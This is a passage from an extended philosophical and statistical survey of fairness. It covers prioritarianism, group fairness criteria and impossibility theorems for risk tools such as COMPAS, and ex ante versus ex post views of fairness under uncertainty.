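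In their central case, they set γ to 1, made welfare the logarithm of consumption, and put zero welfare at consumption of $500 a year, close to the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. Suppose one person consumes $50,000 a year and another $2,500. An extra dollar adds 20 times as much welfare for the poorer person, and priority multiplies this by about 2.9, so the dollar counts about 57 times as much.

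If Americans paid to cut emissions, the prioritarian figure was $2,000 to $5,100 per ton, depending on how fast extra consumption loses its value to the consumer. It was much lower if Africans paid, since losing a dollar harms them more. At the central settings for priority and discounting, the prioritarian figure was higher than the discounted utilitarian one whichever region paid, except at the slowest rates of decline in the value of extra consumption.

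The comparison also removes the discount, so that gap doesn't measure the effect of priority alone. Removing the discount tends to raise the figure, while priority tends to lower it when the people who pay now are poorer than the people the damage will hit. The model assumes that every region keeps getting richer. If each extra unit of consumption were worth as much to the consumer as the last, an undiscounted utilitarian sum would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation, and a γ of just 0.3 was enough to prevent this. The model also treats everyone in a region as having the region's average consumption, so poor people in rich regions get no priority.

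### One child instead of two

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) make a different objection to priority in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*. In their version of Nagel's case, the parent has only one child, who is healthy but has a 50% chance of developing the disability. In the suburb, her welfare will be 70 if she stays healthy and 30 if she doesn't. In the city, it will be 60 or 39. Her expected welfare is therefore 50 in the suburb and 49.5 in the city. They define the units so that someone thinking carefully about her interests alone would choose the option with the higher expected welfare. So the suburb is the better bet for her, and nobody else's welfare is at issue.

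On the square-root view, the city is better, by 7.00 to 6.92. These are half the scores from the case with two children, because the formula treats the child's two possible futures just as it treated two siblings. A weaker priority gives the same result as long as γ is above about 0.17. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this ignores the unity of a person's life. If the single child moves to the suburb and becomes disabled, she has at least had a chance of the 70, which the disabled sibling never had.

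Parfit defends the prioritarian verdict with a pair of cases. In the first, Tom is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. Before we know which, we must choose between raising him to 20 if he is at 10 and raising him to 91 if he is at 80. The second option is worth slightly more to him on average. The second case adds Ted, who is at 80 if Tom is at 10, and at 10 if Tom is at 80. Each option now benefits whichever of them is at the relevant level. The second option is still the better bet for each of them, but Otsuka agrees that here we should help the one who is badly off. Parfit objects that Tom's prospects are identical in the two cases. If a better bet doesn't answer Tom's complaint about being left at 10 in the second case, it is hard to see why it should in the first.

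Otsuka answers that Tom and Ted have competing claims, whereas when Tom is alone, no one's claim competes with his. This makes what we owe Tom depend on whether Ted exists, which separability rules out. The objection will therefore persuade people who already doubt separability more than it will persuade prioritarians. But prioritarians do have to accept the uncomfortable implication that they must sometimes choose what is worse in prospect for everyone their choice affects. Parfit accepts this, and argues that egalitarians often must too. If most other people are at 50, helping Tom when he is at 10 also narrows the gap between him and them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve set aside such comparisons with outsiders when they state their objection.

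A prioritarian could instead apply f to each person's expected welfare. This favours the suburb for the single child, but raises the question of whether fairness concerns prospects or results. *In defense of priority (and equality)* argues that priority, properly understood, can handle both the single child and the siblings, but that prioritarians who defend it this way can no longer use the levelling-down objection against egalitarians.

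## What makes a decision rule fair to groups?

Inequality indices and prioritarian sums are anonymous, so they cannot capture discrimination. If a bank turns down far more creditworthy women than creditworthy men, the complaint depends on which applicants are women. Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several tests of whether a decision rule treats groups fairly, and proved that the main ones usually conflict.

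### Four criteria

Suppose a lender predicts which applicants would default on a loan, flags them as risky and refuses them. A flagged applicant who would have defaulted is a true positive, and one who would have repaid is a false positive. Among applicants the lender doesn't flag, those who default are false negatives and those who repay are true negatives. Two groups of 1,000 applicants might look like this:

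| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would default (true positives) | 350 | 140 |
| Flagged, would repay (false positives) | 150 | 60 |
| Not flagged, would default (false negatives) | 150 | 60 |
| Not flagged, would repay (true negatives) | 350 | 740 |

The base rate of default is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Four criteria are common:

- Demographic parity holds if the rule flags the same share of each group. This lender flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails.
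- Equal error rates, also known as equalized odds or separation, means that both groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who would repay, and the false negative rate is the share missed among people who would default. The lender's false negative rate is 30% in both groups, but its false positive rate is 30% in group A and 7.5% in group B.
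- Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, means that the same share of flagged people in each group have the predicted outcome. Here the share is 70% in both groups, so the lender passes.
- Calibration within groups applies to scores instead of yes-or-no labels. Among the people in a group with a score of 0.3, 30% should have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.

The four-fifths rule in US employment discrimination law is a looser version of demographic parity. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. The lender approves 50% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 62.5%, so it would fail this test too.

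Calibration does not guarantee equal predictive value. Suppose a lender with calibrated scores flags everyone above 0.5. If everyone flagged in one group scores 0.9 and everyone flagged in the other scores 0.6, the predictive values are 90% and 60%.

### Why the error rates differ

The gap in false positive rates follows from arithmetic, as the statistician Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the (positive) predictive value. Then:

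True positives = p × N × (1 − FNR)

False positives = true positives × (1 − PPV) / PPV

FPR = false positives / ((1 − p) × N)

Substituting the first two lines into the last gives her identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

With a predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3, the last two factors multiply to 0.3. Group A's base rate of 50% makes the first factor 1, so its false positive rate must be 30%. Group B's base rate of 20% makes the first factor one quarter, so its false positive rate must be 7.5%. An applicant who would repay is therefore four times as likely to be refused in group A as in group B.

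The lender could lower group A's false positive rate to 7.5% only by changing the group's false negative rate or predictive value. If it kept the predictive value at 70%, it would have to miss 82.5% of the group's defaulters. If it kept the false negative rate at 30%, the predictive value would have to rise to about 90%. That would require better information, and the predictive value would no longer match group B's.

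### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats scores of 5 and above as a prediction of reoffending. Its counts give these rates:

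| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among people with no new arrest, it had labelled Black defendants higher risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the tool's predictive values were similar for both groups. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, objects that ProPublica's statistics did not account for the groups' different base rates.

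By Chouldechova's identity, if white defendants had kept their predictive value and false negative rate but had a base rate of 51%, their false positive rate would have been about 38% instead of 23%. The difference in base rates therefore explains part of the gap between the groups. The rest arises because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest. This explanation does not show that the gap is acceptable. Longer criminal records do not fully account for the gap either. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and charge severity.

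Equalising the false positive rates while keeping predictive values equal would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%. Chouldechova suggests that in some cases it may be better to let predictive values differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. But Green (2022) says in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that an explicitly higher cutoff for Black defendants would often be illegal in the United States.

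### The same conflict for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that, except in two special cases, the conflict also arises for tools that give each person a probability, even though a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. They require calibration within groups. In place of equal error rates, they require that the average score be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who don't.

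The idea of the proof is short. If 100 people have a calibrated score of 0.3, their scores add up to 30, and 30 of them have the outcome. So the average score in each group equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. If x and y are the same in both groups, then for each group's base rate p:

(1 − p)x + py = p

With base rates of 50% and 20%, this simplifies to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1. This is perfect prediction, one of the two exceptions.

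The other exception is equal base rates. The two equations are then the same, and many values of x and y satisfy them. For example, a tool could give everyone the shared base rate as their score, which would meet all three conditions but be useless for telling people apart. Other scores can still violate the conditions even when base rates are equal.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Both results hold whether a computer calculates the risks or a judge estimates them by intuition. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace such conflicts to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed incompatible definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026)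 extends the proof to predictions with more than two categories.

### How much unfairness must remain?

Work from 2026 also measures how large the violations have to be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that for yes-or-no outcomes and any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole:

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × group gap

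Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences in outcomes between members of the two groups with the same score, and imbalance is a weighted sum of the differences in scores between members of the two groups with the same outcome. The group gap is one group's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it.

In the lender's case, group A makes up 71% of the people who would default and 38% of those who would repay, a gap of 0.33. The mean squared error is about 0.16, so the two kinds of unfairness must add up to about 0.33 × 0.16, or 0.053. A third of this comes from the unequal false positive rates. The other two thirds come from approved applicants, of whom 30% default in group A and 7.5% in group B. Equal predictive value concerns only flagged applicants, so it doesn't rule out this difference in default rates.

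The identity implies that an adjustment with no effect on the error can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, while one that makes predictions worse increases the total. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments on the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another. But a small total can be misleading, because violations in opposite directions cancel out. A given total also leaves some choice between rules. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a way to find the rule with the smallest gap in error rates among those with equal predictive value.

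A score can avoid the conflict when outcomes aren't yes-or-no. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone in the lower half gets a score of 0.25 and everyone in the upper half gets 0.75. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half the two groups have the same spread of outcomes. The score is then calibrated for both groups, and people with the same outcome get the same score regardless of group, even though the groups have different averages and the score is far from perfect. The example depends on the groups being alike within each half. Elzayn and Goldin also identify conditions under which the impossibility still holds.

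Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ between groups, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration, if each criterion is applied to the whole range of scores. They also give a minimum size for the violations. For example, if base rates differ by 30 percentage points and a rule flags 70% of one group's defaulters and 10% of its repayers, the gap between groups in the share flagged and the larger gap in error rates must add up to at least 18 points.

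Smola and Smola also prove that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness. If the groups' data differ in any way, a rule that passes every test on the list will fail some other test. Failing that test may not make the rule unfair, since some differences between groups, such as average age, may have nothing to do with fairness. They conclude that designers should choose criteria deliberately for the setting.

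### Outcomes that nobody observes

Checking demographic parity requires only group membership and decisions. Checking the other criteria requires the joint distribution of group, decision and outcome, meaning the number of people in each of the eight cells of the lender's table. Separate totals for decisions and outcomes are not enough. If half of group A would default and the lender flags half of group A, its false positive rate for the group could be 0%, if it flags exactly those who would default, or 100%, if it flags exactly those who would repay.

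A real lender could not fill in this table, because it refuses the applicants it flags and never learns which of them would have repaid. For group A, the lender's records would show 350 people who repaid, 150 who defaulted and 500 with unknown outcomes. From these records alone, the false positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 59%. The default rate among borrowers is 30%, below the true base rate of 50%, so anyone who treated borrowers as typical applicants would underestimate the group's risk. Courts have a similar problem, because a defendant in jail has little opportunity to commit the offences that the score predicts.

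Mistakes in assembling the data can distort some criteria but not others. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff only to people who did not reoffend. The resulting surplus of reoffenders raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and changed the predictive values, but had little effect on the error rates. Similarly, in the lender's table, doubling the number of defaulters in group B raises its predictive value from 70% to 82%, but its false positive rate stays at 7.5% because that rate is calculated only from people who repay.

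The recorded outcome may also be the wrong one. COMPAS data cover arrests rather than crimes, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders more often in one group than in another, the groups' recorded base rates will differ even if their behaviour doesn't. Adjusting the records does not reliably fix this. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 finding by Sariola and colleagues that resampling hiring data to equalise base rates seemed to achieve parity, while data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

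### Which criteria matter morally?

The theorems show that some criteria must be given up, but not which ones. The first argument for equal error rates is that people like the creditworthy applicants in group A did nothing to deserve a higher risk of refusal. Chouldechova connects error rates to penalties. If a high-risk label automatically meant 12 months in jail and a low-risk label meant none, the COMPAS gap would add about 2.6 months to the average sentence of Black defendants who would not reoffend, compared with similar white defendants. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* regard unequal patterns of error as evidence that a decision-maker cares less about one group.

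The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks calibration is the only one of the statistical criteria that fairness requires. In his example, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, each person has a coin with a known bias, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever the chance of heads is above 50%. Suppose one room has ten people with 80% coins and ten with 20% coins, and another has ten with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins. In each room, about half the coins land heads and the algorithm predicts heads for ten people. The false positive rate is 20% in the first room and 40% in the second, and the predictive values are 80% and 60%. Yet the algorithm uses only each person's own chances, and no algorithm could predict better. Calibration holds in both rooms. Demographic parity holds too, but it would fail if the rooms had different numbers of coins biased towards heads.

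One answer is that nobody is to blame for a coin's bias, whereas a person's measured risk may reflect past injustice or poor data about their group. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates can occur without unfairness, but not that they usually do. It is therefore compatible with the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's view that an unequal ratio of false positives to false negatives suggests unfairness without constituting it. The stakes also depend on what the label leads to, since a false positive is a serious harm if the result is jail but may be a benefit if the result is extra support.

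The main argument for calibration is that without it, the same score would indicate different risks in different groups, and a judge would have reason to treat people with equal scores differently. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that everyone belongs to many groups, and that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will not be calibrated for all the others unless it predicts perfectly. For example, ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women with the same rating. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, offer a partial defence, arguing that a system making many predictions can use statistical tools to reduce this problem, even though those tools cannot settle any one person's true probability.

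Calibration also doesn't rule out careless or hostile treatment. A lender could ignore applicants' own records and score them by their neighbourhood's default rate. If the two groups default at the same rate within each neighbourhood, these scores are calibrated, but reliable people in poor neighbourhoods get worse scores than they deserve. In the abstract of a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel grants that calibration does little to guarantee equitable decisions. He also warns that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect, and he often prefers treating people with similar risks alike.

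Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that people do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring is unfair bias. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, find that violating calibration is discriminatory in some cases but not in others, and conclude that arguments from such examples do not generalise. That seems the most reasonable reading of the examples on both sides, including Hedden's.

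Others doubt that statistical criteria are the right way to judge fairness. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms are only loosely connected to what happens to people. One study in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey found that judges departed from risk-based bail recommendations more often for Black defendants, imposing cash bail that the recommendations did not call for. A score could therefore pass every test while the decisions based on it fail. This is a good reason not to test the score alone, but it doesn't discredit the criteria, since researchers can apply the same table to the judges' final decisions.

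### Asking why groups differ

The lender's table does not show why group A defaults more often, which is a central question for causal definitions of fairness. Under one such definition, counterfactual fairness, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto illustrate this with law school admissions. A student's knowledge affects their college grades, admission test score and first-year law grades, but race may also affect the college grades and test score, for example through unequal access to tutoring. A school that accepts this definition should try to predict first-year law grades from the student's underlying knowledge instead of the raw college grades and test score.

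Other causal definitions separate fair routes of influence from unfair ones. In another example from the notes, age influences which subject students choose, and that subject determines their maths course and therefore their physics grades. Age affects grades only through the students' own choices, so the resulting gap seems fair.

These definitions need more than the joint distribution of group, decision and outcome. The same distribution could arise whether or not unequal tutoring explains the gap, so anyone using these definitions has to supply and defend a causal model. It is also unclear what it means to change a person's race or sex while holding everything else fixed. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that if a society steers men towards maths, being likely to study maths is part of what it is to be male there. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replies that causal tests can focus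 on signals of race or sex, for instance by changing only the name on a job application. This is a good way to detect whether an employer reacts to the name, but it misses any earlier disadvantage that shaped the rest of the application.

### Changing the situation around the decision

Green thinks people in this debate focus too narrowly on the moment of decision. A perfectly accurate risk tool would satisfy both equal error rates and calibration. But using it would still send a larger share of Black defendants to jail before trial because, on Green's account, past and present discrimination has put Black people in conditions that raise their risk of committing crimes. This outcome would look fair because the tool had passed both tests.

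Green therefore recommends reducing the differences that feed into the decision, for example by improving access to education, welfare and housing. Green also recommends reducing the harm the decision does, for example by offering people judged high-risk support instead of detaining them. Several US jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and Green reports that reoffending did not increase there. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the policy's effect because there was no comparison group.

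Green describes this approach as an escape from the impossibility results. It can make them matter less, and equal base rates would remove the conflict altogether. But a court ruling on detention this week has to work with existing base rates, so it still cannot equalise both error rates and predictive values. Lowering the stakes would help that court most immediately, since a false positive does less damage if it leads to a meeting with a social worker than if it leads to detention. Green accepts that applying the approach is difficult and politically contested, and offers a series of questions instead of a precise plan.

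## Under uncertainty, is fairness about chances or outcomes?

Two loan applicants with the same calibrated score have the same chance of defaulting, but one may default and the other repay. An ex ante judgement is based on people's prospects before the uncertainty is resolved, and an ex post judgement is based on how people end up in each possible outcome.

The economist Peter Diamond published the standard example of the conflict in 1967. Suppose Ann and Ben have equally strong claims to an indivisible good that is worth 4 to either of them. Its owner can give it to Ann or toss a coin to decide who gets it.

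| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann 4, Ben 0 | Ann 4, Ben 0 |
| Toss a coin | Ann 4, Ben 0 | Ann 0, Ben 4 |

Diamond thought the toss was better, and most people agree that it is fairer. But all four cells contain one person at 4 and one at 0, so the toss doesn't reduce inequality in the result. It changes only the chances, giving Ann and Ben an expected welfare of 2 each instead of 4 for Ann and 0 for Ben.

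### Harsanyi's theorem

Diamond was replying to John Harsanyi, an economist who had offered a proof that seemed to leave no room for this kind of fairness. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from 1955, concerns a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries over what might happen to them. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three premises:

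1. The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse, obeys expected utility theory. Roughly, this means that each outcome has a value and that a lottery is worth the average of these values, weighted by probability.
2. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person also obeys expected utility theory.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto principle.

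It follows that overall value is a sum of individual utilities, on suitably chosen scales. To see why, take any two outcomes and toss a coin between them. By the second premise, the toss gives each person an expected utility halfway between their utilities in the two outcomes. By the first, the overall value of the toss is also halfway between the values of the outcomes. And by the third, overall value depends only on people's expected utilities, because two lotteries that are equally good for each person are equally good overall. So moving everyone halfway from one outcome to the other always moves overall value exactly halfway, and the same holds for every other fraction. Only a straight-line function does this:

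V = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility and a₁ is a fixed weight. Adding a constant to the function would not change the ranking. Anonymity makes the weights equal. Penalizing inequality or giving extra weight to people with low utility would make the function nonlinear.

In Diamond's case, anonymity implies that the outcome is equally valuable whether Ann or Ben gets the good. The first premise implies that a lottery between equally valuable outcomes is as valuable as either one, so the toss is as good as giving the good to Ann. Diamond therefore rejects the first premise. He can keep the other two, since the toss is better for Ben and worse for Ann than giving it to Ann, and the Pareto principle doesn't rank two options when each is better for someone.

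A separate dispute is whether the theorem supports utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that its utilities, which come from rankings of gambles, might not measure well-being. If a person's utility were the square root of her well-being, for instance, Harsanyi's sum would be prioritarian. Greaves replies that before decision theory, "well-being" could refer to any of several scales, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose one. Most philosophers in the rest of this debate choose the same scale, on which a gamble with higher expected welfare is by definition better for the person who faces it.

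The philosopher John Broome offers a way to agree with Diamond and keep the first premise. If a fair toss matters, then "Ben gets nothing after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ben gets nothing and never had a chance", and the numbers in the table omit this difference. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, agrees that anyone who prefers the toss must think the numbers incomplete. This approach keeps the premise but weakens it, because the more facts about an outcome's history count as part of the outcome, the fewer rankings the premise rules out.

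### Four views and three gambles

Egalitarianism and prioritarianism each have an ex ante and an ex post version:

- Ex ante egalitarianism works out each person's expected welfare, and then penalises inequality between these expectations.
- Ex post egalitarianism penalises inequality within each possible outcome, and then takes the average over outcomes.
- Ex ante prioritarianism applies the function f to each person's expected welfare and adds up the results.
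- Ex post prioritarianism applies f to each person's welfare in each outcome, adds up the results, and then takes the average over outcomes.

A third gamble helps separate them. The economist Roger Myerson pointed out in 1981 that people can have the same chances whether or not they get the same outcome. Suppose Ann and Ben both get 4 if the coin lands heads and both get 0 if it lands tails. Each has an even chance of 4, as in Diamond's toss, but they always end up with the same amount. The table below uses the egalitarian score with a constant of 0.3, and square roots for priority.

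| View | Give it to Ann | Toss for it | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ex ante egalitarian | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| Ex post egalitarian | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 2 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both ex ante views rank Diamond's toss above the gift, but rank a shared fate no higher than the toss. The ex post egalitarian is indifferent between the gift and the toss, but prefers a shared fate to either. The ex post prioritarian, like the utilitarian, is indifferent among all three gambles because the formula adds up the same four numbers each time. No view in the table ranks the toss above the gift and a shared fate above the toss.

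Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber show in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* that the pattern is not specific to these formulas. They assume Anteriority, which means that a ranking depends only on the chances each person faces, taken one person at a time. They also assume that an option is better if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in some, and that any two certain outcomes can be compared. Together, these assumptions imply separability for certain outcomes.

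The egalitarian score shows how the proof works. On that score, giving Ann and Cara (6, 6) was better than giving them (4, 9) when Ben had 2, and worse when he had 10. So consider two plans, written in the order Ann, Ben, Cara:

| | Heads | Tails | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | (6, 2, 6) | (4, 10, 9) | 16.5 |
| Plan 2 | (4, 2, 9) | (6, 10, 6) | 16.3 |

Plan 1 has the better outcome whether the coin lands heads or tails. But each person's chances are the same in both plans. Ann has an even chance of 4 or 6, Ben of 2 or 10, and Cara of 6 or 9. Anteriority therefore implies that the plans are equally good, even though Plan 1 is certain to turn out better. Any non-separable ranking of outcomes produces such a pair. Egalitarians must either care about how people's fortunes are correlated, which can't be determined from each person's chances alone, or accept that an option can be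 certain to have a better outcome without being a better option.

### What is wrong with looking only at chances

Fleurbaey gives a case where accepting this seems strange. Suppose climate change will either help people at extreme latitudes and hurt those at low latitudes, or do the reverse, and nobody knows which. Either way, the final distribution will be much worse than without climate change. But if everyone's expected welfare stays the same, ex ante egalitarianism implies that the change is harmless. With the numbers above, two regions that would each have had 2 now face (4, 0) or (0, 4). The ex ante score stays at 4, but the score of the actual distribution is certain to fall to 2.8.

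Ex ante views also have trouble after the coin lands. If Ann wins Diamond's toss, her expected welfare is now 4 and Ben's is 0. Unequal expectations like these made the first toss seem necessary, so they seem to require another toss, and another after that. The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered that the decision can depend on the past, with expectations calculated at one relevant time. Ann and Ben have already had one fair toss, so they don't need another. This stops the repetition, but an ex ante egalitarian must then take account of chances that no longer exist and specify the relevant time.

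A prioritarian who recalculates after each event faces a worse version of the problem. Suppose that after the toss the owner can give either 4 to the winner or 1.5 to each person. Adding the square roots of their welfare gives 2.45 for the equal split and 2 for the prize, so the owner splits. Each person gets 1.5, but would have had an expected welfare of 2 if the owner had planned to award the prize and stuck to the plan. The title of Gustafsson (2022), *Ex-ante prioritarianism violates sequential ex-ante pareto*, names the general difficulty that a view can respect everyone's prospects in a single choice but fail to do so over a series of choices.

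### A better bet for everyone

Ex post views conflict with the ex ante Pareto principle in a single choice. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can make only one of two medicines and must give it to both children. The safe medicine leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8. The risky medicine leaves one child with perfect sight, worth 1, and the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65. Each child is equally likely to be the one with perfect sight.

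| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected welfare of each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky medicine | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

The risky medicine gives each child a better prospect, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it. The ex post egalitarian score is higher for the safe medicine, at 1.6 against 1.545. Ex post prioritarians prefer the safe medicine only if they give enough priority to the worse off. They prefer it when γ is 2, but narrowly prefer the risky one when γ is 1.

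The case simplifies a real decision. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force considered whether to recommend routine mammograms for women in their forties. Routine screening would have prevented some early deaths, but the task force judged that, for each woman, the expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits, and it recommended against routine screening.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa should choose the safe medicine. She might try to justify the risky one by telling each child that a guardian who had her information and cared only about him would have chosen it too. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that a guardian's approval has little weight if it rests on ignorance. Suppose a different medicine were certain to give Adam 1 and Bill 0.65, but Bill's guardian didn't know which child it would favour and so approved of it. If Teresa knew it would favour Adam, she could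 hardly justify her choice to Bill by citing his guardian's approval.

With the risky medicine, Teresa doesn't know which child will lose, but she knows that one will and that a fully informed guardian of that child would object. She also knows that she would side with that guardian, because by assumption she would rightly prefer 0.8 for both children to 1 for one and 0.65 for the other if she knew who would get what. So she would choose the safe medicine if she knew state 1 was coming, and also if she knew state 2 was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it even without knowing which state is coming. Their Principle of Full Information holds that someone who knows they would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state should already rank them that way.

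The principle does not apply if Adam is the only child. Teresa would then want the risky medicine in state 1 and the safe one in state 2, so she cannot infer which she would choose with full information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that it is reasonable for her to choose the medicine that gives him better prospects.

They also allow for Diamond's kind of fairness. The philosopher David Wasserman distinguishes two reasons for valuing equal chances. They might matter only because they guard against favouritism, in which case Teresa doesn't need them if she is impartial. Or a chance might itself be a good that people should share equally. If so, each outcome of the risky medicine includes the fact that the worse-off child had a fair chance of perfect sight, and Teresa must decide how much this makes up for the inequality. She can still decide as she would with full information, but that principle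 no longer tells her which medicine to choose.

A supporter of ex ante Pareto could use this concession. Perhaps Bill has less to complain about if Teresa took the best bet on his behalf, and it is also true in both states that she did. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would answer that the best bet only seemed to be in his interest. Their argument is strong against someone who agrees that only final welfare matters, but weaker against someone who thinks people can have claims to be treated according to their prospects.

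### One person at a time

In *Should we wish well to all?*, Hare (2016) defends acting in everyone's expected interests. He argues that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests when dealing with that person alone, and that many such dealings may add up to a dealing with a group.

To apply this to Adam and Bill, suppose Teresa can treat Adam on Monday and Bill on Tuesday, and the same unknown fact determines which of them the risky medicine will suit. On each day, the risky medicine is the better bet for that day's patient. If she gives it to both, she does what Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say she should not do, yet it is hard to say which day's decision was wrong.

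An ex post egalitarian can reply that both days involve both children. Once Adam has taken the risky medicine, giving it to Bill as well guarantees that one child will have 1 and the other 0.65. The egalitarian score is slightly higher if Bill gets the safe medicine instead (1.573 rather than 1.545). If Bill is going to get the safe medicine, the score is higher if Adam gets it too (1.6 rather than 1.573). This reply is consistent, but it means that Teresa cannot decide how to treat Adam until she knows about Bill, even if the two children live on different continents and never meet. That is a serious drawback for someone who finds separability attractive, though egalitarians already give up separability in cases without risk.

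### A compromise for shared risks

Ex post prioritarianism ranked the worse bet higher for Otsuka and Voorhoeve's single child, and it can do the same for a group whose members all get the same outcome. Suppose Ann and Ben can each receive 1.5 for certain, or take a gamble with equal chances that both get 4 or both get 0. The gamble has an expected value of 2 for each of them, but the expected sum of square roots is higher for the certain option, at 2.45 against 2. Fleurbaey objects that this ranking overrides people's own interest in taking a risk, with no inequality to justify it.

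His alternative replaces each outcome with Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent, the equal level that would be just as good, and averages these over outcomes. With square roots, the equivalent is 1 for (4, 0), 4 for (4, 4) and 0 for (0, 0). The gamble with a shared fate is therefore worth 2, more than the certain 1.5, while Diamond's toss is worth 1. The method respects people's expected interests when they all share the same risk, and penalises inequality when their outcomes differ.

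Fleurbaey proves that anyone who accepts three conditions must accept something like this. First, an option is better if it is certain to turn out better. Second, when there is no risk, an option is better if it is better for everyone. Third, when everyone is sure to end up equal, an option is better if it gives each person higher expected welfare. Any ranking that meets these conditions must favour the option whose equally distributed equivalent is higher on average.

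The method still assigns no value to Diamond's toss unless the welfare numbers already include its fairness. It also makes one part of a population much harder to evaluate separately, except in the utilitarian case. People deciding about the future might have to consider how well off the dead were, even though their decisions won't affect the dead.

### Whose prospects?

All these arguments assume that a person has a single expected welfare. The philosopher Anna Mahtani disputes this in *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017). She argues that a person's prospects can depend on which name or description a decision-maker uses to think of them, and that the ex ante Pareto principle therefore gives inconsistent results.

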